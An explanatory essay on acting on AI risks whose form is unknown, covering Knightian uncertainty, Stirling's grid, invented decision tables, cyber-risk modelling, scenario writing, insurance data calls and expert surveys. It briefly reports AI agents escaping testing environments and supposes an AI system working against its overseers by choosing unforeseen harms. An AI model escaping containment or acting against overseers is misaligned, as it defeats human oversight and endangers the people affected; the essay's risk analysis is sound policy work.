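# Acting on AI risks whose form is not yet known: forecasts, strategic foresight and thresholds

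## What it means to know a risk but not its form

People who make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) often know what kind of harm a system could help cause without knowing what form it would take. For example, advanced AI systems can already help with some of the tasks involved in a cyberattack, but nobody can say with much confidence who will use them for this, against whom, how, or how often. A criminal gang might lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, a state might cut off part of a neighbour's electricity, or the damage might come in a way that no planner has anticipated.

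Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) use the same example in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They wrote it after AI agents from several companies had escaped their testing environments. They point out that a government may know that a system can assist with certain cyber tasks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

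A risk's manifestation is the concrete form in which it turns into harm (who or what causes the harm, how, and to whom). A minister can be sure that a class of harm is real and still have to decide on laws and budgets without knowing its manifestation. Economists and scholars of technology faced this problem long before AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

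Nearly everyone in this debate starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot tell whose house will burn this year, but it knows from its records roughly how many houses in ten thousand will. By pooling the houses, it turns each owner's uncertainty into a fairly steady cost. Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can form such a group, because the case is "in a high degree unique".

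Cyberattacks that use capable AI agents fall between the two. There are many past attacks to count, but the attackers did not have these tools, so the records come from a somewhat different population.

People who cite Knight often omit his qualification that, in a single decision taken on its own, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. A person facing such a decision turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and treats it like any other odds. Knight also thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them by almost any similarity. Both points support putting probabilities on AI risks, and anyone who cites Knight against forecasting has to address them. But he added that people should weigh the size of the stakes, and how often they will face similar stakes again, alongside the odds.

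"Deep uncertainty" is a later and wider term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term planning from the research institute RAND, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the conceptual model that describes how the main forces shape the future;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in that model;
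3. how to value the possible outcomes.

All of them appear in the cyber case. Two experts may disagree about the model, for example about whether a more capable AI system gives more help to the attacker or to the defender who uses it to find and repair the same flaws. Experts who share a model may still put very different numbers into it. And people who accept the same numbers may disagree about how many months of delay to a useful product would be justified to spare one hospital from an attack.

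The words "cannot agree" extend the definition beyond Knight's by making deep uncertainty a condition of a group. Even if a forecaster has a precise, well-argued probability, the decision is deeply uncertain if the official and the developer involved hold equally precise probabilities that differ by a factor of fifty. More measurement may narrow that gap, but it will not resolve a disagreement about values. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a single "best guess" about the future can fail when something unexpected happens.

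Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, applies the idea to AI law. She criticises the practice, best known from the European Union's AI Act, of sorting AI systems into tiers by the risk they pose. She argues that for certain technologies both the probability and the impact of bad outcomes are incalculable, so "risk" is the wrong word for what the regulator faces. Her argument fits failures that nobody has yet seen better than it fits harms such as routine online fraud, which recur often enough for someone to count the cases.

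### Stirling's grid

Fry's complaint conflates not knowing how likely an outcome is with not knowing what the outcomes are. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, put the two in a grid. In the version he gives in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, the rows describe knowledge about likelihoods and the columns describe knowledge about outcomes.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
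|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Risk here has Frank Knight's meaning, which is uncertainty with measurable probabilities. Road accidents and familiar diseases usually fall into this category, and ordinary risk assessment methods suit them.

In the uncertainty cell, people can describe the outcome clearly but have no firm basis for estimating its probability. Stirling's example in *Politics in the language of uncertainty* is nuclear meltdown. Regulators' models suggested that a given reactor would suffer a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl in 1986 and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, he puts the observed rate at worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years, which is 250 times as high. Four meltdowns are a small sample, and the three at Fukushima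 had a common cause. But counting Fukushima as a single accident only halves the observed rate, which is still more than a hundred times the modelled rate.

Ambiguity is disagreement about what the outcomes mean. People may dispute what counts as a harm, whose harm matters, or which alternatives to compare. If one adviser asks which option is safest and another asks whether a product is worse than what is already on the market, they can read the same data and reach opposite recommendations without either making a mistake.

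In a state of ignorance, people have not identified some of the possibilities. The standard example is CFCs, chemicals that people thought were safe and inert until scientists found they were damaging the ozone layer. Knight briefly allowed for something similar when he mentioned occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

The line between the rows is open to dispute. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018), a paper on the governance of synthetic biology, reports the Bayesian objection. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, hold that a person can always state one, that doing so is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes, and that probabilities can adequately represent gaps in knowledge. Other probability theorists answer that there can be situations with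 no firm basis for any particular distribution, and that asserting one anyway is a pretence of knowledge. The nuclear figures do not settle this, because a Bayesian can reply that the modellers were overconfident and should have spread their beliefs more widely. That reply works well for the rows but less well for the columns, since nobody can divide probability in any detail among outcomes that are not on the list, and can at best reserve some for "something else".

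### Where an AI risk of unknown form sits

A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that a decision-maker is aware of, while an unknown unknown is one the decision-maker has not noticed. The form of an AI-assisted cyberattack is a known unknown, and its place on the grid depends on how finely one describes it. "AI systems contribute to serious cyberattacks" is a well-defined outcome with disputed odds, so it is uncertainty in Stirling's sense, on the left of the bottom row. Any list of the specific ways this could happen would be incomplete, so the form of the attack falls under ignorance, on the right of that row.

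CFCs are therefore an imperfect comparison, because in that case the class of harm was unknown too. A closer one is in a 2010 *Nature* article, where Stirling recalls how slowly authorities acknowledged new routes of transmission for spongiform encephalopathies, the group of brain diseases that includes mad cow disease. They knew of this kind of disease but did not recognise how it was spreading through animal breeding and the food chain. People outside an official body may already suspect a risk that it does not know about. Stirling adds that dissenting voices gave early warnings in both this case and the ozone case, before anyone formally listed either as a possible risk.

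A hazard can also move between Stirling's categories. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* applied these categories to four cases of disease and found that the same disease could look like a manageable risk at one moment, while at another there was only ignorance, even if nobody admitted it.

The list of manifestations is also likely to stay incomplete because harms can arise from how an AI system interacts with its surroundings. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats the two together as complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce effects that nobody can easily infer from the parts. One example in the paper is an AI system that runs wastewater plants. If it malfunctions, untreated effluent escapes. If the same kind of system also controls the water that cools data centres, a single failure can reach much further. Because the form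 of the harm depends on what people have connected to the model, even a laboratory that tested the model thoroughly before release could not list every form the harm might take.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely ignores harm that cascades unpredictably through connected systems. One could answer that people can often foresee a class of harm without foreseeing the form it will take, and that a regulator could read the definition that way. How much the definition covers would then depend on how broadly a harm is described, just as a risk's place on the grid does.

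### Three things a forecast can be about

Arguments about whether AI risks are predictable go wrong when one person is talking about when a capability will arrive and the other about what form a disaster will take. AI forecasts try to predict at least three kinds of things, and success at predicting one is little evidence that the others can be predicted.

One unknown is when a capability will arrive, such as when an AI system will be able to break into a well-defended network without human help. Forecasters can work from trends, but the trends do not always track the capability they want to predict. Kolt and colleagues note that a model's average error during training falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data and computing power, while the specific abilities that come with the improvement remain hard to predict and can seem to appear suddenly.

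Another unknown is how often harm will occur once the capability exists. This depends on how many people want to misuse the system, how well defenders use it, and what access the developer allows. A forecaster could correctly predict the month the capability arrives and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attacks that follow. Incident counts help in estimating that number, but only after the harm has begun.

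The form of a harm is hard to forecast because someone has to write down the possible answers before asking the question. A form that nobody thought of can be included only under "other". Even if a panel put 30 percent on "other" and later events showed that the figure was sensible, a hospital could not use it to decide whether to buy backup servers or retrain its staff. Such a probability can help people decide how much to spend on protection in general, but it helps very little in choosing protection against any particular harm.

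### Two dilemmas about timing

Even if the form of a harm becomes clear only with experience, waiting for that experience may be unwise. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why in 1980, and the problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it cheaply, but they do not yet know its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, users and infrastructure depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

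Technologies do settle in this way. Stirling lists the QWERTY keyboard, narrow-gauge railways and light-water nuclear reactors as choices that crowded out their alternatives. AI may be partway through the same process. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures that put the share of firms using AI at 8.7 percent in 2023 and 20.2 percent in 2025. Each year of growth adds to what a late restriction would disrupt, although using AI is not the same as depending on it, and a firm that started using a chatbot last year can presumably stop.

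The evidence dilemma is closely related to Collingridge's. Régis and colleagues describe it as a choice policymakers must make between acting on limited information and waiting for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm. Collingridge was concerned with the loss of control over a technology as it spreads. The evidence dilemma would remain even if control never weakened, because the conclusive data may consist of the harm itself, such as a catastrophic attack.

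Kolt and colleagues argue that, for harms that spread through connected systems, the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates, contrary to what people usually assume. They compare this to border closures in a pandemic, which do the most good when information is poorest and much less once the disease is everywhere. The comparison favours early action only if the harm spreads in that way and the early measure would work, and an official may not know either at the time.

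AI companies already have some of the evidence that policymakers lack. Régis and colleagues trace the dilemma partly to this information gap and partly to weak evaluations, since a system's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. A government can narrow the gap by requiring companies to disclose what they know, but this does not help with questions that the companies cannot answer either.

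### Four views and one invented decision

*Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines strategic foresight as a structured way of using ideas about several plausible futures to prepare for change, without trying to "get the future right". A threshold is a level of computing power, capability or estimated risk, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act when a system crosses it.

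Four views compete over how to act when the form of a risk is missing:

- **Estimate probabilities.** People should put numbers on what they believe, however rough, and act on them.
- **Build resilience.** Society should strengthen its capacity to absorb harm and recover whatever the source, as a guide for policymakers supported by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, recommends.
- **Take precautions.** Where the worst outcome is bad enough, protection should come before proof.
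- **Plan with strategic foresight.** Decision-makers should test plans against many futures and adapt as events unfold. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, gives one motive for this view when he argues that predictions made under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Thresholds are a tool that holders of any of these views might use.

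To compare these views, suppose a developer is about to release a model that may make serious cyberattacks easier, and a government can respond in one of four ways. The table gives the loss from each response in three possible futures. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Each figure includes both the harm done by the response itself and any damage it fails to prevent.

| Response (invented figures) | No harm | Harm in the foreseen form | Harm in an unforeseen form |
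|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and monitor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Build general defences | 13 | 46 | 46 |
| Prepare a plan with triggers | 8 | 40 | 51 |
| Restrict release now | 30 | 35 | 40 |

Waiting leads to no loss if no harm comes, and to the full loss of 100 if it does. General defences, such as backups and trained repair crews, involve a loss of 13 even when nobody needs them, and they work equally well against either form of harm. The plan with triggers is a set of measures that the government prepares now and starts when an agreed warning sign appears. Keeping it ready involves a loss of only 8, and it works better against the attack its planners expected than against one they had not imagined. Restriction leads to a loss of 30 in a harmless future, because people go without a useful product, and it prevents most of the damage in the other two futures.

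The table simplifies a real decision. Parties in deep uncertainty would dispute many of the cells. The figures in the last column are guesses about how well each response would cope with a surprise, because nobody could calculate them for a form of harm that nobody has described. The table also gives no probabilities for the three futures, and the four views differ on whether anyone should supply them.

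## The case for estimating probabilities and acting on them

People who want officials to estimate probabilities argue that nobody can avoid betting on them. An official who does nothing about a risk is betting that it is small, and one who bans a product is betting that the danger is large enough to justify the ban. So it is better for officials to write down their estimates, let other people criticize them, and change them when new evidence comes in.

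Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report by the AI risk organisation SaferAI and several partners. They hope specific figures will help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may mean very different things, and may not find out until they give numbers. They also criticise companies that apply safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold but never measure the risk itself, because those companies cannot know how much the safeguards reduce it.

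A probability estimate can be quite rough and still be good enough for a decision, as the invented table in the previous section shows. This is a reply to critics who say that such estimates often have no basis.

### Expected loss on the invented table

To find the expected loss of a response, multiply the loss in each possible future by the probability of that future and add up the results. The rule is to choose the response with the lowest total. Suppose the government puts the probability of no harm at 0.80, of harm in the foreseen form at 0.12, and of harm in an unforeseen form at 0.08. The expected loss of the plan with triggers is then:

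0.80 × 8 + 0.12 × 40 + 0.08 × 51 = 15.28

The table below gives the result for each response under three sets of probabilities, listed in the same order (no harm, foreseen form, unforeseen form).

| Expected loss (invented figures) | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and monitor | **3.0** | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Build general defences | 14.0 | 19.6 | 39.4 |
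| Prepare a plan with triggers | 9.1 | **15.3** | 38.0 |
| Restrict release now | 30.2 | 31.4 | **36.0** |

Waiting is best if harm is very unlikely, the plan is best in the middle case, and restriction is best if harm is likely.

The same arithmetic gives the probabilities at which the best choice changes. Suppose the foreseen form always accounts for three-fifths of the total probability of harm. Waiting then has the lowest expected loss when that total is below about 13 percent, the plan is best between about 13 and 75 percent, and restriction is best above that. So an official who accepts the losses in the table and still chooses to wait is acting as though the total probability of harm were below about 13 percent.

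Probably the best argument for rough probabilities is that they help people see which disagreements matter for a decision. Suppose a plan is worth adopting once the chance of harm passes a threshold somewhere between 5 and 20 percent. Two advisers who put the chance at 20 and 60 percent should both recommend the plan. If their estimates were 5 and 20 percent, they would disagree about what to do, and it would be worth gathering better evidence.

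The rule assumes that a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Someone who thinks a very large disaster is worse than the cost of its damage suggests can enter a bigger loss in the table, but the arithmetic gives no way to work out how much bigger it should be.

### Building a number for a harm that has not happened

When a harm has never happened, analysts have no past cases to count, so they break it into parts. They can often find evidence about some of these parts.

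Murray and colleagues began by combining types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In one of them, criminals in the middle of a five-level scale of skill break into a small company through software that faces the internet. They steal and encrypt its data and then demand money. For each scenario, the yearly loss is the product of four factors:

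yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts calculated an attack's probability of success from the probabilities of its steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success at the step before. In an invented example, an attack with five steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 90 percent, the attack succeeds about 59 percent of the time, so a modest improvement at every step nearly doubles the success rate.

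The analysts then used crime data, case studies and expert review to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Next, they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular problem from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. When a new AI system solves harder problems, an analyst can use those answers to make a new estimate without questioning the experts again.

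An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), described a six-part attack on a large American company but estimated the probability of success for only one step. The later work covers whole chains, which takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked only on the small-company ransomware scenario. For each factor and test problem, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. A full set for this one scenario could require 50 such estimates from each expert.

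A computer combines the ranges by simulation. It draws a value for each factor from that factor's range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many times. In each run it takes all the values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very bad results.

Ranges grow quickly when they are multiplied. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success does $200,000 of damage. These best guesses give a yearly loss of $20 million. If the experts are 90 percent sure that each true figure is within a factor of three of their best guess, the yearly loss ranges from about $250,000, with every figure at the bottom of its range, to about $1.6 billion, with every figure at the top.

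All four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much, so the simulation gives a narrower range. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the runs fall between about $2 million and $180 million. The average of the runs is about $49 million, more than twice the best guess, because the high runs are further from the best guess than the low runs are. Expected loss uses this average, so it depends heavily on the high end of the ranges, where experts usually know least.

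The real estimates had the same lopsided shape. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' figures implied an average increase in loss that was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played five different experts. In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two. The analysts attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. A gap that wide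 could easily change which row of the decision table an official uses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

### Writing the scenarios that are missing

The cybercrime models start from attacks that criminals already carry out. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with harms that nobody has described yet, and they think an incomplete list of outcomes is a deeper problem than missing probabilities. When regulators assess a new drug that may damage the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like and roughly how harmful it is, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. If they did not know the liver was at risk, they would not know what to measure.

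The probabilities of all possible outcomes also have to add up to one, and the outcomes have to be distinct enough to count separately. An analyst with an incomplete list must either divide all the probability among the listed outcomes, which makes them look more likely than they are, or guess how much to reserve for the missing ones. Relying on history leaves more outcomes off the list. Carpenter and colleagues use the writer Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

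Under one proposal, one group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. After each round, an agency would combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and commission another story. The stories have to specify places, times and quantities, because an underwriter can do little with "AI causes a disaster". A good story also includes a point at which somebody could have stopped the disaster, which gives planners something to work on even if the estimates are poor.

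Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is supposed to restrain both groups. The writers can imagine terrible things freely, and the underwriters can still decide that these will almost never happen.

The formal model in the paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that only God knows about. Each imagined kind arrives at random at an average rate λ per year and does average damage ξ, so it adds λ × ξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does not write scenarios notices each kind only with probability π, and so on average misses this much of it:

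(1 − π) × λ × ξ

In another invented example, a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years and does $10 billion of damage adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of noticing it will underestimate the yearly loss by $150 million on average, and will also underestimate how much losses can vary. In the model, writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts have started to notice the same risks. An agency should continue as long as another round is worth more than it costs, and it may never have a reason to stop if new kinds of harm keep appearing.

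Much of this result follows from how Carpenter and colleagues set up the model. They measure the ordinary analyst's error against the scenario process's estimate, and in the main version they assume that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero. They also consider underwriters who are too frightened, in which case an analyst who ignores a lurid story can end up closer to the truth. The model shows how much an agency could gain from good scenario writing, but only experience could show whether real writers and underwriters are good at it.

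### Asking insurers about a hypothetical disaster

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that it do the same for AI.

Congress created a terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the attacks of September 11. Insurers must offer cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which it describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond.

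In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer estimates its total losses and works out how much it would pay and how much the government would pay. For an earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants, the estimated losses totalled more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

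Carpenter and colleagues expect several benefits from a version for AI. Officials would get cost estimates for disasters that have no history, and insurers would get practice thinking about them. Insurers could build on what they already know, because a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals does much the same damage whether or not the attackers used AI. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that the discipline of underwriting would lead insurers to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, which is their reply to people who worry that the exercise would spread panic.

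That reply is weaker than it looks, because in the terrorism data call the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Insurers would estimate a very large loss even for an absurd scenario if it were described in enough detail. The exercise therefore gives the size of a loss (ξ in *Dark Speculation*) but not its frequency (λ), and calculating an expected loss requires both. The Treasury could also ask for frequencies in an AI version, but those are the hardest for insurers to estimate. According to the policy site EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data for predicting them. It also cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits.

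Carpenter and colleagues accept that size is another difficulty, since an AI disaster could spread across the world and set off others, while the disasters in the Treasury's scenarios mostly stay in one place. They think trying is still justified because the cost is low. That seems right for the loss estimates, which would help anyone planning for recovery even if nobody ever agreed on the odds.

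### What 272 experts estimated

Asking experts for the probability of a whole class of harm is much quicker than modelling every route to it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

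For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

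The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the four risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

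Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the risks jointly and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 percent. The categories also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, that could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

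The word "catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. A 21 percent chance of a million deaths would call for a different response from a 21 percent chance of losing $100 billion, and the average does not show which the experts had in mind. This matters especially for cyberattacks because Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Some experts may have imagined a worse version of ordinary cybercrime, and others an attack unlike any before it.

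The figures may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The panel also disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, so the averages for these combine widely different estimates.

The most useful part of the study for a policymaker should be the difference between the two columns, because it is an estimate of what action could achieve. For weapons and cyberattacks, mitigations lower the estimated probability by nine percentage points. If a catastrophe meant a loss of exactly $100 billion, that reduction would be worth $9 billion over five years. But the survey did not specify the mitigations, so experts may have imagined different ones. The study therefore gives some reason to believe that acting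 is worth a lot, but a government cannot use it to choose which measure to pay for.

### The scenarios nobody listed

All of these methods share a weakness. An expected loss is a sum over a list of outcomes, so any harm missing from the list counts as zero. Leaving out a harm can therefore only lower the total.

Overlooking unforeseen forms of harm can change which option in the decision table has the lower expected loss. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.81 for no harm, 0.11 for the foreseen form and 0.08 for an unforeseen form. The plan with triggers then has an expected loss of about 15.0, compared with 19.0 for waiting. An analyst who overlooks unforeseen forms might add their 0.08 to "no harm". The expected losses would then be about 11.5 for the plan and 11.0 for waiting, so the analyst would recommend waiting.

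Murray and colleagues left the remainder out of their estimates. They chose scenarios that were realistic and, where possible, already common, which makes sense for studying today's crime but leaves their models exposed to the Lucretius problem. Saeri and colleagues used categories broad enough to include unexpected kinds of cyberattack. This captures much more of the remainder but gives less practical guidance.

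In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues try to shrink the remainder by writing more scenarios. They take whatever is left as given, and their model doesn't estimate its size. They recommend varied teams, because writers tend to invent things similar to what they already know. They also warn that writing many scenarios may make people overconfident, so that they underestimate what they have missed. An AI system working against its overseers might choose harms they had not imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for experts to check one another's work.

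The remaining option is to put a number on "something else", as the last column of the decision table does. No calculation will produce that number, but an official can test how much it matters by holding the foreseen form at 12 percent and raising the probability of an unforeseen form from zero, taking the difference out of "no harm". The plan with triggers is the best choice until the probability of an unforeseen form reaches about 51 percent, so two officials with very different estimates below that level would still choose the same plan. General defences are then best up to about 59 percent, and restriction is best above that.

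This answer works only if the guessed losses in the last column are about right. If an unforeseen attack did 500 units of damage under the plan instead of 51, even an 8 percent chance of it would raise the plan's expected loss from about 15 to about 51 and make the plan the worst of the four choices.

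## The case for resilience over restrictions based on forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, think governments should focus on resilience rather than restrict AI based on estimates like these. Someone could share their doubts about the estimates and still think resilience is not enough.

### Why the estimates may be too weak for policy

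In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases in a group of similar ones, which forecasters call a reference class. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which records it uses, which is accurate enough to set a price. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that caused mass deaths as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI system, or whether people would lose control of it.

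A forecaster can also reason from a model, as scientists do with asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often large ones happen without having seen any. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model for those. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American think tank AEI, makes the related argument that risk-management rules suit older software, which engineers designed precisely, better than generative AI, which adapts continually and interacts with complex human systems.

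Forecasters are left with personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The estimates still differed this much after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. More recent estimates also rest on personal judgement. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

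Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. She will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her 1 percent minimum affects only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely changes her score on those. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

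That number depends heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough, so a habit of exaggerating small risks is easier to detect than the essay suggests. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about events that resemble human extinction, so the objection still holds for forecasts of such events.

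Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release certain models openly owes them and their users an explanation, and a panel's average guess does not provide one.

This principle is harder to apply than it looks, because deciding not to restrict AI also exposes people to a risk, and they could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and evidence about forecasting cannot settle it.

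The argument is also weaker for more ordinary harms. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that there is no useful reference class or precise model for AI risk in general. That claim is too strong for cybercrime, where Murray and colleagues could start from crime data, even if their results were rough. Daniel Carpenter's proposed insurance exercise is another partial answer, at least for the cost of unprecedented disasters.

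### What forecasters reply

A staff member at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, replied to the 2024 essay, arguing in part that critics of probabilities rely on them too. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, they are estimating a probability in words.

Forecasts can also be useful when there are few good precedents. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined estimate was 34 percent in the middle of that month, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, when newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This supports forecasting, but the event was only weeks away and new evidence arrived constantly, so it is better evidence that people could forecast next year's cyberattacks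 than that they could forecast extinction this century.

A better reply is that people can use numbers to show how they would change their minds. Two people who disagree about AI could each write down how much their estimate would move if hackers used AI to shut down a national power grid for a day. Even if both starting estimates were worthless, the exercise would help them see what evidence to look for.

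Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully predict benchmark results and economic effects. They object mainly to burdensome restrictions based on estimates of extinction risk. They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". One commenter asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

### Speculative and stochastic risks

Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly that some risks may turn out to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. Unless somebody diverted it, the asteroid was either going to hit or not, so the 2 percent reflected only the limits of the measurements, and more observations settled the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold,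 which further study is unlikely to resolve.

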